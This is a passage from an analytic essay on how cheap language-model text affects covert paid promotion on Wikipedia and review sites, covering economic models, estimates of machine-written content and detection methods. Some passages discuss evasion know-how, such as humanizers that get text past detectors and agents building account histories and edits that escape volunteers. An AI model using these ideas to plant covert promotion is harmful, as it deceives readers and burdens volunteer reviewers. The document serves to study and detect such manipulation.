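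Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using the new models to attack competitors, but they could not see who wrote the reviews or whether a model had helped. They found no significant change in the number of reviews or in how similar the texts were, though mass production might be expected to change both. Trustpilot had already removed the reviews it considered fake, and its filter may have caught invented praise more often than invented complaints. Real customers with complaints can use chatbots too, although it is hard to see why they would respond within a few days to a release aimed at software developers.

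Software agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, can now post text as well as write it. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) describes how someone could flood a scientific conference with machine-made papers. It cites experiments in which an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced a paper in under 20 minutes for $2.33 and finished the job 94% of the time. A second agent could submit the paper for less than a dollar. But finishing a paper is much easier than getting it accepted, and a seller of Wikipedia articles has to deliver articles that don't get deleted.

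Agents could also watch a page for changes. If that cut the monitoring cost of the article in the table from $110 to $10, a surviving article would cost $1,260, 30% less than the handwritten one. Press coverage and the expected penalty would make up $560 of the $630 spent on each attempt.

### When readers can still trust what they read

These calculations are for one seller. If planting covert promotions gets cheaper for every seller, the value of each placement also changes, because readers see more of them and learn to discount what they read. Two papers from 2006 contain most of the theory.

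*Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) opens with a 1999 campaign in which a promotional firm's staff posted on Britney Spears fan boards to recommend a new singer, Christina Aguilera. Mayzlin wanted to know why anyone would keep believing such boards once they knew marketers were posting there.

In Mayzlin's model, two companies sell rival products at the same price, and one product is better. The companies and some early customers know which one, and those customers post honest praise for it. Each company can also post praise for its own product, at a cost. A new customer reads one message chosen at random, without knowing who wrote it, and decides what to buy. With only two products, criticizing the rival's product works the same way as praising one's own.

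One more message of praise makes less difference on a board that already has many. The better company gets honest praise from its customers for free, so it has less reason to pay for more. The worse company gets no free praise, so it plants more messages. Even so, the better product receives more praise in total, counting both honest and planted messages, and a customer who follows the recommendation is right more often than wrong. The messages are worth believing only if planting is expensive enough to stop the worse company from catching up and some reviewers are honest.

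Mayzlin expected planting to remain costly because a marketer had to join a community, learn how its members talked and answer them, which in Mayzlin's view "rules out automated promotion". Language models have removed that barrier. In Mayzlin's economic model, dividing all planting costs by ten has the same effect on companies' choices as making each sale worth ten times as much. Mayzlin proved that more valuable sales make recommendations less reliable, so in the model lower planting costs do too.

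The next table applies Mayzlin's formulas to an invented case. Early customers post ten honest messages, and a sale is worth 200 units of money. Planting N messages initially costs N²/2 units, so each message costs more than the last.

| Cost of planting | Planted by the better company | Planted by the worse company | Chance that a random message praises the better product | Companies' combined spending |
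|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 7 | 67% | 28 |
| One tenth | 18 | 22 | 56% | 40 |
| One hundredth | 66 | 71 | 52% | 47 |

As planting messages gets cheaper, relying on the board becomes close to tossing a coin, and the companies spend more in total. Each message costs more than the last, so at the original rates the 40 messages in the second row would have cost more than 14 times as much as the ten in the first. Even at a tenth of those rates, they cost more in total than the first ten did. The ten honest messages now make up less than a tenth of the board.

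The model fits some of the evidence from before chatbots. On Yelp, restaurants that had just received bad reviews were more likely to have suspicious favourable ones, and on Amazon, products' ratings fell after their sellers stopped buying reviews. Mayzlin thought regulation was most needed where honest opinions are scarce and the stakes are high, such as in forums on cancer treatment. Many Wikipedia articles about companies also have few disinterested contributors, though readers there see a single negotiated text instead of a random message.

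Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, shows that planted messages can help readers learn more from a forum if companies with better products plant more of them than companies with worse ones, because the messages then exaggerate a real difference. Readers learn less if the companies with worse products plant more, as in Mayzlin's model. The outcome depends on whether an additional planted message, after its cost, is worth more to a company with a good product or to one with a bad product.

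Dellarocas also argues that when honest opinions are already precise, every company would be better off if nobody could plant reviews. But readers expect some planting and discount all praise, so a company that abstained would look worse than it is. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race" and says that filters which make planting more costly would reduce the waste. Cheap text instead lowers the cost, and if it does so equally for everyone, readers may learn about as much as before while companies pay for more praise that cancels out. Companies would then have more to gain from better filters than consumers would, though Dellarocas expected this to happen anyway as forums grew.

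The two papers therefore point to different harms from a fall in cost. In Mayzlin's model the reader gets worse advice, while in Dellarocas's trap the main loss may be the money that companies spend. *Manipulation through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020) suggests that the product's price helps determine who manipulates more. It models a company that chooses its price and how much to bias its reviews. Companies with good products and companies with bad ones always add some bias. At a low price the company with a bad product adds more, because even a lukewarm impression will persuade people to buy. At a high price buyers need strong evidence, which a good product comes closer to providing, so the company with a good product gains more from adding bias, and consumers can benefit from the manipulation. Even so, in at least one of the two cases the company would do better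 if it could credibly promise not to manipulate its reviews.

All three models assume that readers know how much planting to expect. A sudden fall in cost makes that assumption false for a time, because companies plant more while readers still trust reviews as much as before. Early users of cheap text gain most during that period.

### Who pays for the checking

The seller's costs don't include the time someone else has to spend checking the text. Huang and colleagues had an AI agent with web search fact-check the articles in their study. Checking cost an average of 17.86 cents per article, about 12 times as much as writing one, and searches accounted for roughly two-thirds of the checking cost. For articles from Grok-4.1-Fast, the cheapest model, checking cost 169 times as much as writing.

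On Wikipedia, volunteers check the drafts. At 1.45 cents each, a thousand drafts cost their sender about $15. If a volunteer needs half an hour to follow up the citations in each one, checking them all takes 500 hours. A promotional draft can take longer to check than false news, because the volunteer also has to find out what it omits. Scientific conferences have the same problem. The paper on denominator gaming estimates the burden on unpaid reviewers at thousands of hours, and adds that someone whose paper is rejected can send it to the next conference at almost no cost.

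Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia Editors Crack Down on AI-Generated Drafts* reports that volunteers who review new Wikipedia drafts say they are overrun with model-written text. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could skip the discussion for machine text that plainly hadn't been checked, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's remarks to its user or cites sources that don't exist. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the rule is meant to let volunteers delete bogus text as quickly as others can generate it.

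The fast route deals with careless text. The seller in the first table pays a person to check the article for an hour, which is enough time to remove a chatbot's remarks and a false reference. A draft cleaned up this way still goes through the ordinary discussion. Wikipedia's page *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* describes another route, for the work of editors who have used AI. Volunteers have to establish when the editor started using AI, and they can rule out most edits from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

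Careless sellers probably also help careful ones. Whether a draft survives depends on how closely volunteers check it, and time spent on hopeless drafts leaves less for plausible ones. A flood of bad text could therefore raise q for a competent firm that wrote none of it.

### New customers

Wiki-PR's $2,000 was more than many small businesses would pay for an article. Based on the figures in the first table, using a language model doesn't make articles much more affordable for them, because an article with a fair chance of lasting still costs the seller well over $1,000.

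However, a small business can now try to get an encyclopedia entry without hiring a seller. Its owner can ask a chatbot to write one and submit it, with no sources beyond the company's own website and no plan for defending it against deletion. The entry is very unlikely to survive, but the attempt takes only a few minutes. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that new articles flagged as machine-written are often self-promotional, as one would expect if many of the writers are promoting themselves rather than working for a client.

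These amateurs may become customers of professionals. The Orangemoody network found its victims among people whose drafts Wikipedia had declined, and more declined drafts give such a firm more people to approach.

Money was rarely the obstacle on open review sites. Any restaurant could afford ten surviving reviews at $2 each, so a price of 52 cents makes little difference. The saving matters more to someone who wants hundreds of reviews, or reviews of dozens of rivals. Lerman and colleagues found the strongest effects among companies with the fewest reviews and those with the most. A company that already has thousands of reviews would need a large batch to move its average.

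### What a placement is worth once models repeat it

The calculation so far covers only costs, but language models may also make a placement worth more to clients by repeating it. A client who values an article at $1,000 won't buy it even if the price falls from $1,800 to $1,460. If the client comes to believe that chatbots will repeat the article to potential customers, and so values it at $2,000, they will buy it even at $1,800.

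Reputation firms already use AI models' reliance on Wikipedia to sell their services. In CommPRO's *The Wikipedia Paradox*, Sam Michelson, founder of the reputation management firm Five Blocks, argues that a messy Wikipedia page used to reach perhaps 1,000 people, whereas AI models now repeat it to millions. In one of his examples, Wikipedia still listed someone as a "key person" at an investment fund five years after they had left, every model repeated the error, and every prospective client asked about it. The article ends with an offer to show readers what chatbots say about their company.

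Everything-PR's *The Wikipedia Hub*, a guide on a public relations news site, calls a company's Wikipedia entry "citation infrastructure". It recommends a 12-step process for building the entry and an 8-step audit every 90 days. By the site's own index, Wikipedia accounts for 26% to 48% of ChatGPT's ten most-cited sources when people ask about companies, people and similar subjects, compared with 8% and 18% in 5W's broader counts.

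These pages show what firms sell and what they expect customers to fear, but not that the service works. Michelson's figure of 1,000 readers is a guess, and neither page compares chatbot answers before and after an edit with answers about similar companies that made no edit. Both recommend disclosed editing through Wikipedia's talk pages, so they aren't advertising covert work. But a client who accepts their argument and then finds volunteers slow or unwilling to make the edits has the same reason to look for a covert seller as Wiki-PR's customers had.

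If the argument is right, it also changes how long the text has to survive. A client who wants to impress human readers needs it to stay up for years, but to enter a model's pretraining data it only has to be there on the day the developer copies the site. For an article that volunteers usually find within a few months, that could make q much higher and the cost per success much lower. Retrieval makes monitoring more valuable, because the text has to be up when the model searches. The quarterly audits that Everything-PR recommends would suit a client who cares about live search.

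### What cheap text cannot supply

One objection is that text was never the hard part. Wikipedia still requires independent coverage, and a model cannot make a newspaper cover a software company. Editors distrust new accounts that arrive with a finished article about a business. A verified review needs a real purchase. In the first table, accounts and sources together make up half the cost of the article and 89% of the cost of the verified review, and cheaper writing does not reduce either expense.

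Lerman and colleagues found no significant change in verified reviews after OpenAI's releases, while unverified reviews shifted. A verified review requires a purchase, and better models don't lower that cost, so cheap text is a much smaller threat to sites that require one.

The objection holds in part for sources. A seller can produce articles for a website that looks like a news outlet at a cent or two each, much as Wiki-PR used the public contribution pages of CNN and Yahoo. But Wikipedia's editors keep a public list that ranks publications by reliability, and Everything-PR warns its readers that coverage in the outlets at the bottom cannot show that a company deserves an article. A new website with no reputation would not help much either if a volunteer looked into it. Fake sources therefore work best when volunteers are short of time, and cheap text reduces the time they have.

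Account histories give weaker protection, because a Wikipedia account's history is mostly earlier edits, which are largely text. Sellers can't backdate an account, so they have to start early, but an agent can make minor corrections for months at a much lower cost than a person. The $50 price for accounts in the first table may therefore also fall. The price for Amazon reviewers probably won't, because their history consists of things they bought.

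The objection is weakest for changes to existing articles. Clients like AGRA did not need a new article, and removing a criticism requires no new source. Cheap text saves little work here too, because there is hardly anything to write. The hard part is knowing which sentence to change and keeping the change unnoticed, and an agent that reads the article's whole history and watches every new edit could make both easier.

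## How much machine-written promotion has been found?

Researchers have found plenty of machine-written text on Wikipedia and indirect signs of it on review sites, but nobody has measured how much of it is covert promotion. Published estimates of machine-written content on the English Wikipedia run from about 1% to about 20%. They differ mainly because one group counted every article in a subject area, another counted only new articles, and the highest figure also includes drafts that may never become articles.

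### New articles and drafts

For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff of Princeton University ran 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 through two AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. One, GPTZero, is a commercial product whose workings are secret. The other, Binoculars, is open-source and scores a text by how predictable it is to two language models.

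The researchers also tested 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was using a model to write them, and adjusted each tool until it flagged about 1% of these. GPTZero then flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the 1% of false alarms gave 4.36%, which the researchers treat as a minimum because they could not count the machine-written articles that the tool missed. Binoculars flagged 96 of the new articles, including 45 that GPTZero had also flagged. No older article was flagged by both tools, so nearly all of the 45 are probably machine-written.

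The researchers then read the edit histories of these 45 articles. Eight promoted small businesses, restaurants, websites or similar subjects. One linked to a YouTube video with fewer than 100 views about a winery. Another claimed that notable people had lived on a British estate. The moderator who deleted that article pointed out that one reference was labelled "fictional" and that the house was up for sale. Another eight articles pushed a political viewpoint, five of them by a user writing about Albanian history whom Wikipedia later banned for running several accounts. Three others were translations, and some of the rest came from people who write many articles on a hobby, such as snakes or fungi.

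The paper's abstract calls the flagged articles "often self-promotional". Eight of the 45 were promotional, or 18%, and with so few cases the true share could easily be as low as 9% or as high as 31%. Many of the promotional pages were their author's first article and cited only the subject's own website. They look like the work of owners, since a professional with Wiki-PR's experience would have avoided these mistakes.

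A later estimate is much higher. Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student at the French research institute Inria, co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has looked for machine-written text on Wikipedia since 2023. Working with the detection company Pangram, Lebleu found that about 20% of new articles and drafts were machine-written in late 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026, according to an interview in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the interview, adds that Pangram wrongly flagged no text from before ChatGPT, which makes the estimate a cautious minimum.

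The two studies do not establish that machine writing rose fivefold between them. Lebleu's count includes drafts, many of which Wikipedia's reviewers reject, so the share among published articles may well be lower. Pangram may also detect text that GPTZero missed in 2024. The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. Wikipedia's new rules on AI text may have discouraged people, or they may have switched to newer models whose style Pangram cannot yet detect.

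Pangram has a good reputation. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2025 University of Chicago study that found almost no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages. Such a test covers only the models that existed at the time, and it is weak evidence of how well Pangram detects text edited to evade it.

### The encyclopedia as a whole

New articles are a small part of Wikipedia. To estimate how far models have changed the older ones, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, used no detector and counted words instead. Models favour certain words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", and those words have become more common on Wikipedia. Suppose that a word normally has frequency f, that a model revising a text changes its frequency by a proportion r, and that models have revised a share η of all the text. The observed frequency should then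 be:

f × (1 + η × r)

If a word normally appears 100 times in a million words and a model's revisions double that, r is 1. Finding the word 101 times in a million then implies that η is 1%. The count for one word is too noisy to rely on, so the researchers chose the η that best fit the counts for many words.

Researchers measured how much a model changes word frequencies by having GPT-4o-mini revise some of Wikipedia's best articles. They took normal frequencies from the 2018 to 2020 versions and subtracted the trend that predated chatbots. They estimated that by January 2025, models had affected about 1% of the text in certain subjects. The estimate varied with the words they chose, and it depends on Wikipedia's writers using models roughly as the experiment did.

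An estimate of 1% for all articles is compatible with 4% for new ones, since most articles are older than ChatGPT. The 1% estimate is little help in measuring promotion, though, because Huang and colleagues studied art, biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, philosophy, physics and sports, but not business, where most of the clients in earlier sections would appear.

Machine writing is more common on the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages dating from 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers use for training. They used two detectors and estimated each one's error rate using texts of known origin and pages that predate chatbots. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The figure was 11.6% for the few hundred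 most linked-to domains, a group that includes Wikimedia, and 27.5% for the least linked-to, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

Much of that text is advertising, but little of it is covert. A dog-walking service that uses a chatbot to write its website, for example, is still openly promoting itself. The study also shows that Pangram's clean record on old Wikipedia articles does not carry over to other kinds of page. On web pages from before chatbots, the raw count from an open version of Pangram was well above the corrected estimate, partly because of false alarms.

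### Real sources that do not support the text

Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and academics to edit, brings in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. It knows who its editors are, so it can examine their work more closely than outside researchers can. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education reports that its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran Pangram on all 3,078 articles that people in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, and none of those predated ChatGPT. About half of the staff then spent a month checking the 178 by hand.

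Wiki Education expected to find invented references in the articles that Pangram flagged, but only 7% had any. In more than two-thirds, plausible sentences cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education does not report the same check on articles that Pangram passed, so it is unclear how much worse the machine-written ones were than ordinary student work.

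Volunteers have found machine-written text that its cited sources do not support. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes a machine-written passage in an article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited genuine German and French texts, but the French one was about a different species. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reported in September 2026 that every flagged passage in his courses had failed verification in some way, according to Wiki Education's account of a panel discussion in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

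A promoter is safer citing a real source that does not support the text than inventing one, because a volunteer in a hurry will click on the reference, see a newspaper article about the right company and move on. To find the fault, the volunteer has to read the article and compare it with the sentence. Wiki Education says its staff spent far more time cleaning up than the editors had probably spent writing.

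The students were not selling anything, and warnings worked on them. From mid-2025, the organisation sent an automatic email to anyone whose text Pangram flagged. It had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to live articles that autumn, but only 5% did. By July 2026 the flagged share of students' text, including exercises and practice drafts, had dropped to just above 10%. But Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to count the machine-written text that Pangram misses. Students who ran chatbot answers through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to get past detectors, would make the warnings look more effective than they were. Covert sellers have a stronger reason than students to use one.

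Articles written by people can also cite machine-written sources. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, or about one in nine, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Many of the people who added these references were probably volunteers who found an article through a search engine and took it for journalism. Still, a seller who needs press coverage for a client can see that many such references get into the encyclopedia.

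The table sets out how each group arrived at its figure.

| Source | What it counted | Method | Check for false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* | 2,909 new English articles, August 2024 | GPTZero and Binoculars | About 1% of articles from before March 2022 | At least 4.36% |
| Le Fil IA, on Lebleu's estimate | New articles and drafts | Pangram | None on text from before ChatGPT | About 20% in late 2025, 15–16% in early 2026 |
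| Huang and colleagues | All articles in eight subjects, to January 2025 | Word frequencies | Trend before chatbots subtracted | About 1% in some subjects |
| Wiki Education | 3,078 articles from its own programmes, from 2022 | Pangram, then checks by hand | None on articles from before ChatGPT | 5.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million web pages, 2019–2026 | Two detectors | Errors estimated by type of page | About 24% in August 2026 |

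### Review sites

Companies that run review sites publish the number of reviews they removed, which measures their own policing. Trustpilot reports that it removes around 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has barely changed from year to year, and that its software finds about 82% of those. Lerman and colleagues cite these figures but in one place describe the 6% as a share of unverified reviews only. In that case the share of all reviews removed could be much lower, because unverified reviews make up only about 40% of those they collected from the site.

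If the 6% is a share of all submitted reviews and every removed review was fake, then a filter that catches nine fakes in ten would mean that 6.7% of submissions are fake. A filter that catches three in ten would mean that 20% are fake, with most of them still online. Trustpilot cannot tell from its removals alone which figure is closer to the truth. A steady 6% could mean that machine-written text has changed nothing, or that more fakes now arrive and a larger share get through.

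Other platforms' removal counts have the same limits. The share of reviews that Yelp filters depends on how strict its software is. Amazon deletes bought reviews slowly, so a count on any given day would miss many that it later judges to be fake. Removal totals also don't show whether people or machines wrote the fakes. Trustpilot's 6%, for example, includes both.

Lerman and colleagues looked for signs of machine-written reviews without using detectors. After OpenAI's releases and price cuts, ratings shifted slightly towards one star, and it became slightly more common for a company to receive 20 or more unverified reviews in one day. The increase in these batches was strongest about three days later. The researchers read the batches as a sign of machine-written reviews that had got past the filter, since they consider so many unverified reviews in a day unlikely under normal conditions.

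The estimated rise is tiny, at 0.004 percentage points, or roughly 160 extra batches over ten events and some 72,000 companies. At an average of 37 reviews a batch, that would be about 6,000 reviews, or 1% of the unverified reviews posted in those weeks. The before-and-after comparison is only marginally significant, although the day-by-day analysis supports it more strongly. Large batches are also less strange than the researchers suggest. By their paper's figures, about one unverified review in five arrived in a batch of 20 or more, and half of the days they studied came before a release or price cut. A company that emails all its customers on the same morning could produce such a batch honestly.

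Lerman and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many reviews on the site are machine-written. Their method detects only the change in the week after each event, so it would miss a seller who used a model steadily throughout 2023 and 2024. Researchers who have tried to identify individual machine-written reviews by style disagree about whether it can be done. In a 2023 study that Lerman and colleagues cite, Gambetti and Han found AI-generated reviews more often among businesses with little traffic. These reviews tended to give higher ratings and to come from accounts with little history. Paid reviews would be expected to fit this pattern, but so would a favorable review by a new user who had a chatbot tidy up the wording.

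### Why none of these figures counts paid promotion

A detector estimates whether a text was machine-written, but it cannot tell whether someone was paid to write it. Wiki Education's students used chatbots but had no clients, while Wiki-PR's freelancers wrote for clients and did not use chatbots. Machine writing and paid promotion can occur separately, so knowing how common each is would not show how often they coincide. If 15% of new articles were machine-written and 3% were covert paid work, the share that was both could be anything from zero to 3%.

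These methods are also most likely to miss skilled paid work. Much of it changes existing articles, as in the case of AGRA, where the edits removed criticism. A deletion leaves no new text for a detector to score, and a sample of new articles won't include it. Detectors also miss short insertions because they need a reasonable length of text. The Princeton researchers left out articles under 100 words. A professional who does write a new article can have a person check it first.

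A paid review on Trustpilot could count as verified if the reviewer bought the product and the seller refunded them later, as happened with Amazon's paid reviewers. Lerman and colleagues would then have placed it in their comparison group of trustworthy reviews. If such reviewers also started using new models as soon as OpenAI released them, the study would understate the effect.

Sage Ross of Wiki Education believes that promotion has grown. He argues that AI has made it easy for promoters to write in Wikipedia's neutral tone, which used to take effort, and that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits so quickly. His impression deserves some weight because he has edited Wikipedia for many years and sees a lot of new editors' work, but he gave no figure for how many obscure articles promoters have altered.

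Software agents can now edit unaided, which makes counting harder still. Wikipedia blocked one agent's account, TomWikiAssist, in 2026. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that June that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles. TomWikiAssist's name strongly suggested that it was an AI agent, but an agent working for a covert seller would use an ordinary name, and the minor corrections that built up its account history would mostly be too short for a detector to judge. A count of blocked agents, like a count of removed reviews, would therefore miss those that were never caught.

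### What a study of the overlap would need

To measure how much paid promotion is machine-written, researchers would need evidence of payment that does not depend on the style of the text. In an older study, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio identified products with bought reviews by watching sellers recruit reviewers on Facebook. Researchers could come close to this measurement, which is still missing, at least for Amazon, by repeating that work now and running the bought reviews through a detector. For Wikipedia, they could start with accounts that volunteers have blocked for undisclosed paid editing, with sellers' client lists, or with articles they had openly commissioned, with Wikipedia's permission, from a seller.

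They would also have to test the detector on advertising prose. Pangram's clean record comes from ordinary articles and student essays, and a professional publicist's smooth, upbeat writing might look more like a chatbot's. The 210 articles that Wikipedia deleted in the Orangemoody case would be a good control, because they all date from 2015 or earlier and any that Pangram flagged would be a false alarm. Wikipedia's administrators can still read deleted pages, although outsiders cannot.

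The sample should include edits to existing articles as well as new ones, and the researchers should save each page when it appears, before volunteers delete the worst ones. The sample would also need to be large, because if 2% of 3,000 new articles were covert paid work, there would be only 60 cases. If the detector flagged half of those, the true share could still be anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

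A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake might help estimate how much paid work nobody has caught. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose investigators identify 40 paid articles from the behaviour of accounts and 30 from sellers' client lists, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100, of which they have found 58. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an article more likely to be on the other. But articles from careless sellers would probably turn up on both lists and those from careful sellers on neither, so the true total would be higher than 100.

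No published study appears to have done all this. The Princeton researchers came closest for Wikipedia, finding eight promotional articles among the 2,909 they sampled, or about 0.3%. They looked for promotion only among machine-written articles, so they could not measure how much promotion people still write by hand, and they had no evidence that anyone had been paid. For reviews, Lerman and colleagues inferred a commercial motive from the timing and the ratings but did not identify any buyers. Review platforms know more about their accounts than either group could, but Trustpilot's published removal rate does not separate bought reviews from other fakes, or machine-written reviews from the rest.

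## How is covert promotion detected, and which signals still work?

Unless they run a sting operation, investigators of covert promotion don't see the payment. They infer it from the wording of the text, the history of the account that posted it, and links between accounts or between products that share reviewers. Wording is now weak evidence because a language model can change it for a cent or two. An account's history still takes time to build, although software agents can do part of the work. Links are the hardest to avoid, because a seller who needs hundreds of reviews or edits has to find hundreds of willing people or believable accounts, and usually reuses the same ones.

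### Promotional wording

Researchers tried early on to detect promotion by its tone. A discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, cites a paper from about 2013 that found measures of writing style detected promotional articles very well. The researchers trained a program on articles that volunteers had labelled as advertising. Useful clues included "peacock" terms, Wikipedia's name for empty praise such as "legendary", and "weasel" terms, vague attributions such as "experts say". Because volunteers had already recognised the promotion in those articles, the result is weak evidence that the program could detect promotion nobody had noticed.

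In *Content-Based Conflict of Interest Detection on Wikipedia*, Orizu and He looked for conflicts of interest in the content of articles and described the task as harder than detecting vandalism. Unlike most vandalism, a conflict of interest may leave no visible sign on the page.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could recognise breaches of Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They used much older models, namely GPT-3.5, a January 2024 preview of GPT-4, and Mistral-Medium. The test material paired passages that Wikipedia editors had changed between 2004 and 2019 for not being neutral with the editors' replacements. The researchers gave each model 300 passages, half of them biased, and varied the instructions from a minimal definition of neutrality to the full text of Wikipedia's policy, with and without ten worked examples.

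The best combination was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the instructions made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 without examples called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium leaned toward calling them neutral. The models' explanations suggest that they relied heavily on strongly subjective adjectives. People find the task hard too. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, human judges identified the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time. The test also treats whatever the editor wrote as neutral, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

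GPT-4 was much better at rewriting biased passages than at spotting them. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, and crowdworkers judged its versions more neutral than the editors' in 70% of their ratings. A neutral tone is therefore no longer good evidence that the writer knows Wikipedia or means well.

The Wikimedia Foundation is making promotional wording rarer. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, its Tone Check feature uses a language model to prompt newcomers to revise promotional language before they publish. The Foundation has tested the feature and turned it on by default at some partner wikis, but Phabricator still lists the rollout to all wikis as open. The prompt helps honest newcomers because fewer volunteers will undo their work. But covert promoters see it too, which leaves volunteers with less promotional wording to spot them by.

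Brett Hollenbeck, an economist who studied Amazon's fake-review market, told Nautilus in *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that many programs trained on review text work badly because paid reviewers have a strong monetary incentive to get past Amazon's filter. Language models now also help people who could not write a convincing, natural-sounding review themselves.

### Signs of machine writing

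Volunteers can also look for signs that a machine wrote the text. Lebleu, who co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that the group began when a few editors noticed unnatural writing on Wikipedia and managed to produce similar text with ChatGPT. This taught them some of the chatbot's catchphrases, which they could then look for in other articles. Searching for these phrases finds careless work quickly, but they change from one model to the next.

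The group's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* warns volunteers not to trust their own impressions too much. According to the research it cites, heavy users of language models can tell about 90% of the time whether a machine wrote an article. The guide is advice, not Wikipedia policy.

AI-text detectors automate the same judgement and also make mistakes. In the Princeton study, GPTZero and Binoculars disagreed about most of the new articles they flagged. The Signpost's review of that study noted that critics have repeatedly questioned the reliability of such software. Promoters can also disguise the style of machine-written text, so passing a detector is poor evidence that a person wrote it.

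Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting unreviewed machine text avoids much of this uncertainty, because administrators can act on obvious leftovers, such as invented references, without a detector's score. But a draft that a professional has checked will rarely contain such leftovers.

Checking whether the cited sources support the text takes volunteers much longer, but it still works because it doesn't depend on style. A promoter can pass this check only by finding real support for each sentence.

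### Account histories

Before language models could write a passable article, many paid accounts were identifiable by their behaviour. TonyBallioni, Heilman and colleagues (2018) published a list of accounts that Wikipedia's volunteers had identified as undisclosed paid editors, and sorted them into three types. One type made just over ten minor edits, went quiet for a few days and then created a promotional article. These accounts waited because Wikipedia lets a new account publish an article directly only once it is four days old and has made ten edits. The list comes with a warning that accounts not on it may still be paid.

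Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020) used this list to train a program in *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*. Bayer (2020) describes the data in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*. The paid examples came from 1,006 known accounts in 23 sockpuppet investigations and another 98 that the researchers identified by hand. For comparison, they used articles created in March 2019 by users with fewer than 200 edits, after checking by hand that those users didn't appear to be paid.

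The researchers gave three standard classification methods simple measurements, including the number of categories an article belonged to, the average time between an account's edits, and the share of an account's edits that changed fewer than ten bytes (roughly ten characters). The last was among the most useful because it picks up the small edits an account makes to gain extra rights.

The best program reached an AUROC of 0.983 when it used both kinds of measurement. AUROC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen paid article higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program outperformed ORES, the scoring system that Wikipedia then used to find damaging edits. Using only the account measurements, the researchers could also identify the paid editors, with an AUROC of 0.94.

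Performance on new pages seems to have been far worse. In the comments under Bayer's article, the editor SmartSE, who had assembled the data and created many of the measurements, wrote that an earlier version had classified about half of unseen articles as paid. SmartSE added that the earlier version's test scores had been similar to the published ones, though the final version may have improved. If half of all new articles were flagged and one in ten were paid, at least four out of five flags would be wrong.

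The data may explain this. The 23 investigations may represent the habits of a few firms, as Bayer notes, and a program can learn those habits without learning what paid editing in general looks like. The ordinary articles also came from a single month, so any difference between that month and the years when the paid accounts were active would have helped the program in the test but not afterwards.

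Other editors in the same discussion argued that professionals would adapt. One cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. Bri, another editor who had supplied data, thought that firms working for wealthy clients probably knew the investigators' methods. But Bri also thought that most of the volume came from less sophisticated operators who could not change as fast, and that a program that filtered out those operators' work would leave volunteers more time for the rest. On Wikimedia Phabricator, an editor reports that paid editors have already learned which features of a page protect it from quick deletion, but would still welcome anything that lightened the volunteers' load.

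An account's age and number of edits mean less than they did, since agents can build up an edit history with little effort. The choice of articles is harder to hide, because the client wants a particular page changed. According to Bayer's summary, paid editors worked on a limited number of titles, while genuine users edited more widely in their field. To look like a genuine user, a promoter has to contribute to many articles that no client is paying for. Those contributions have to survive other editors' scrutiny, which takes time even with a model's help.

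### What 95% accuracy means for newcomers

Suppose 1% of new accounts are paid, and a program catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. Among 10,000 new accounts, the program flags 95 of the 100 paid accounts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged accounts are paid.

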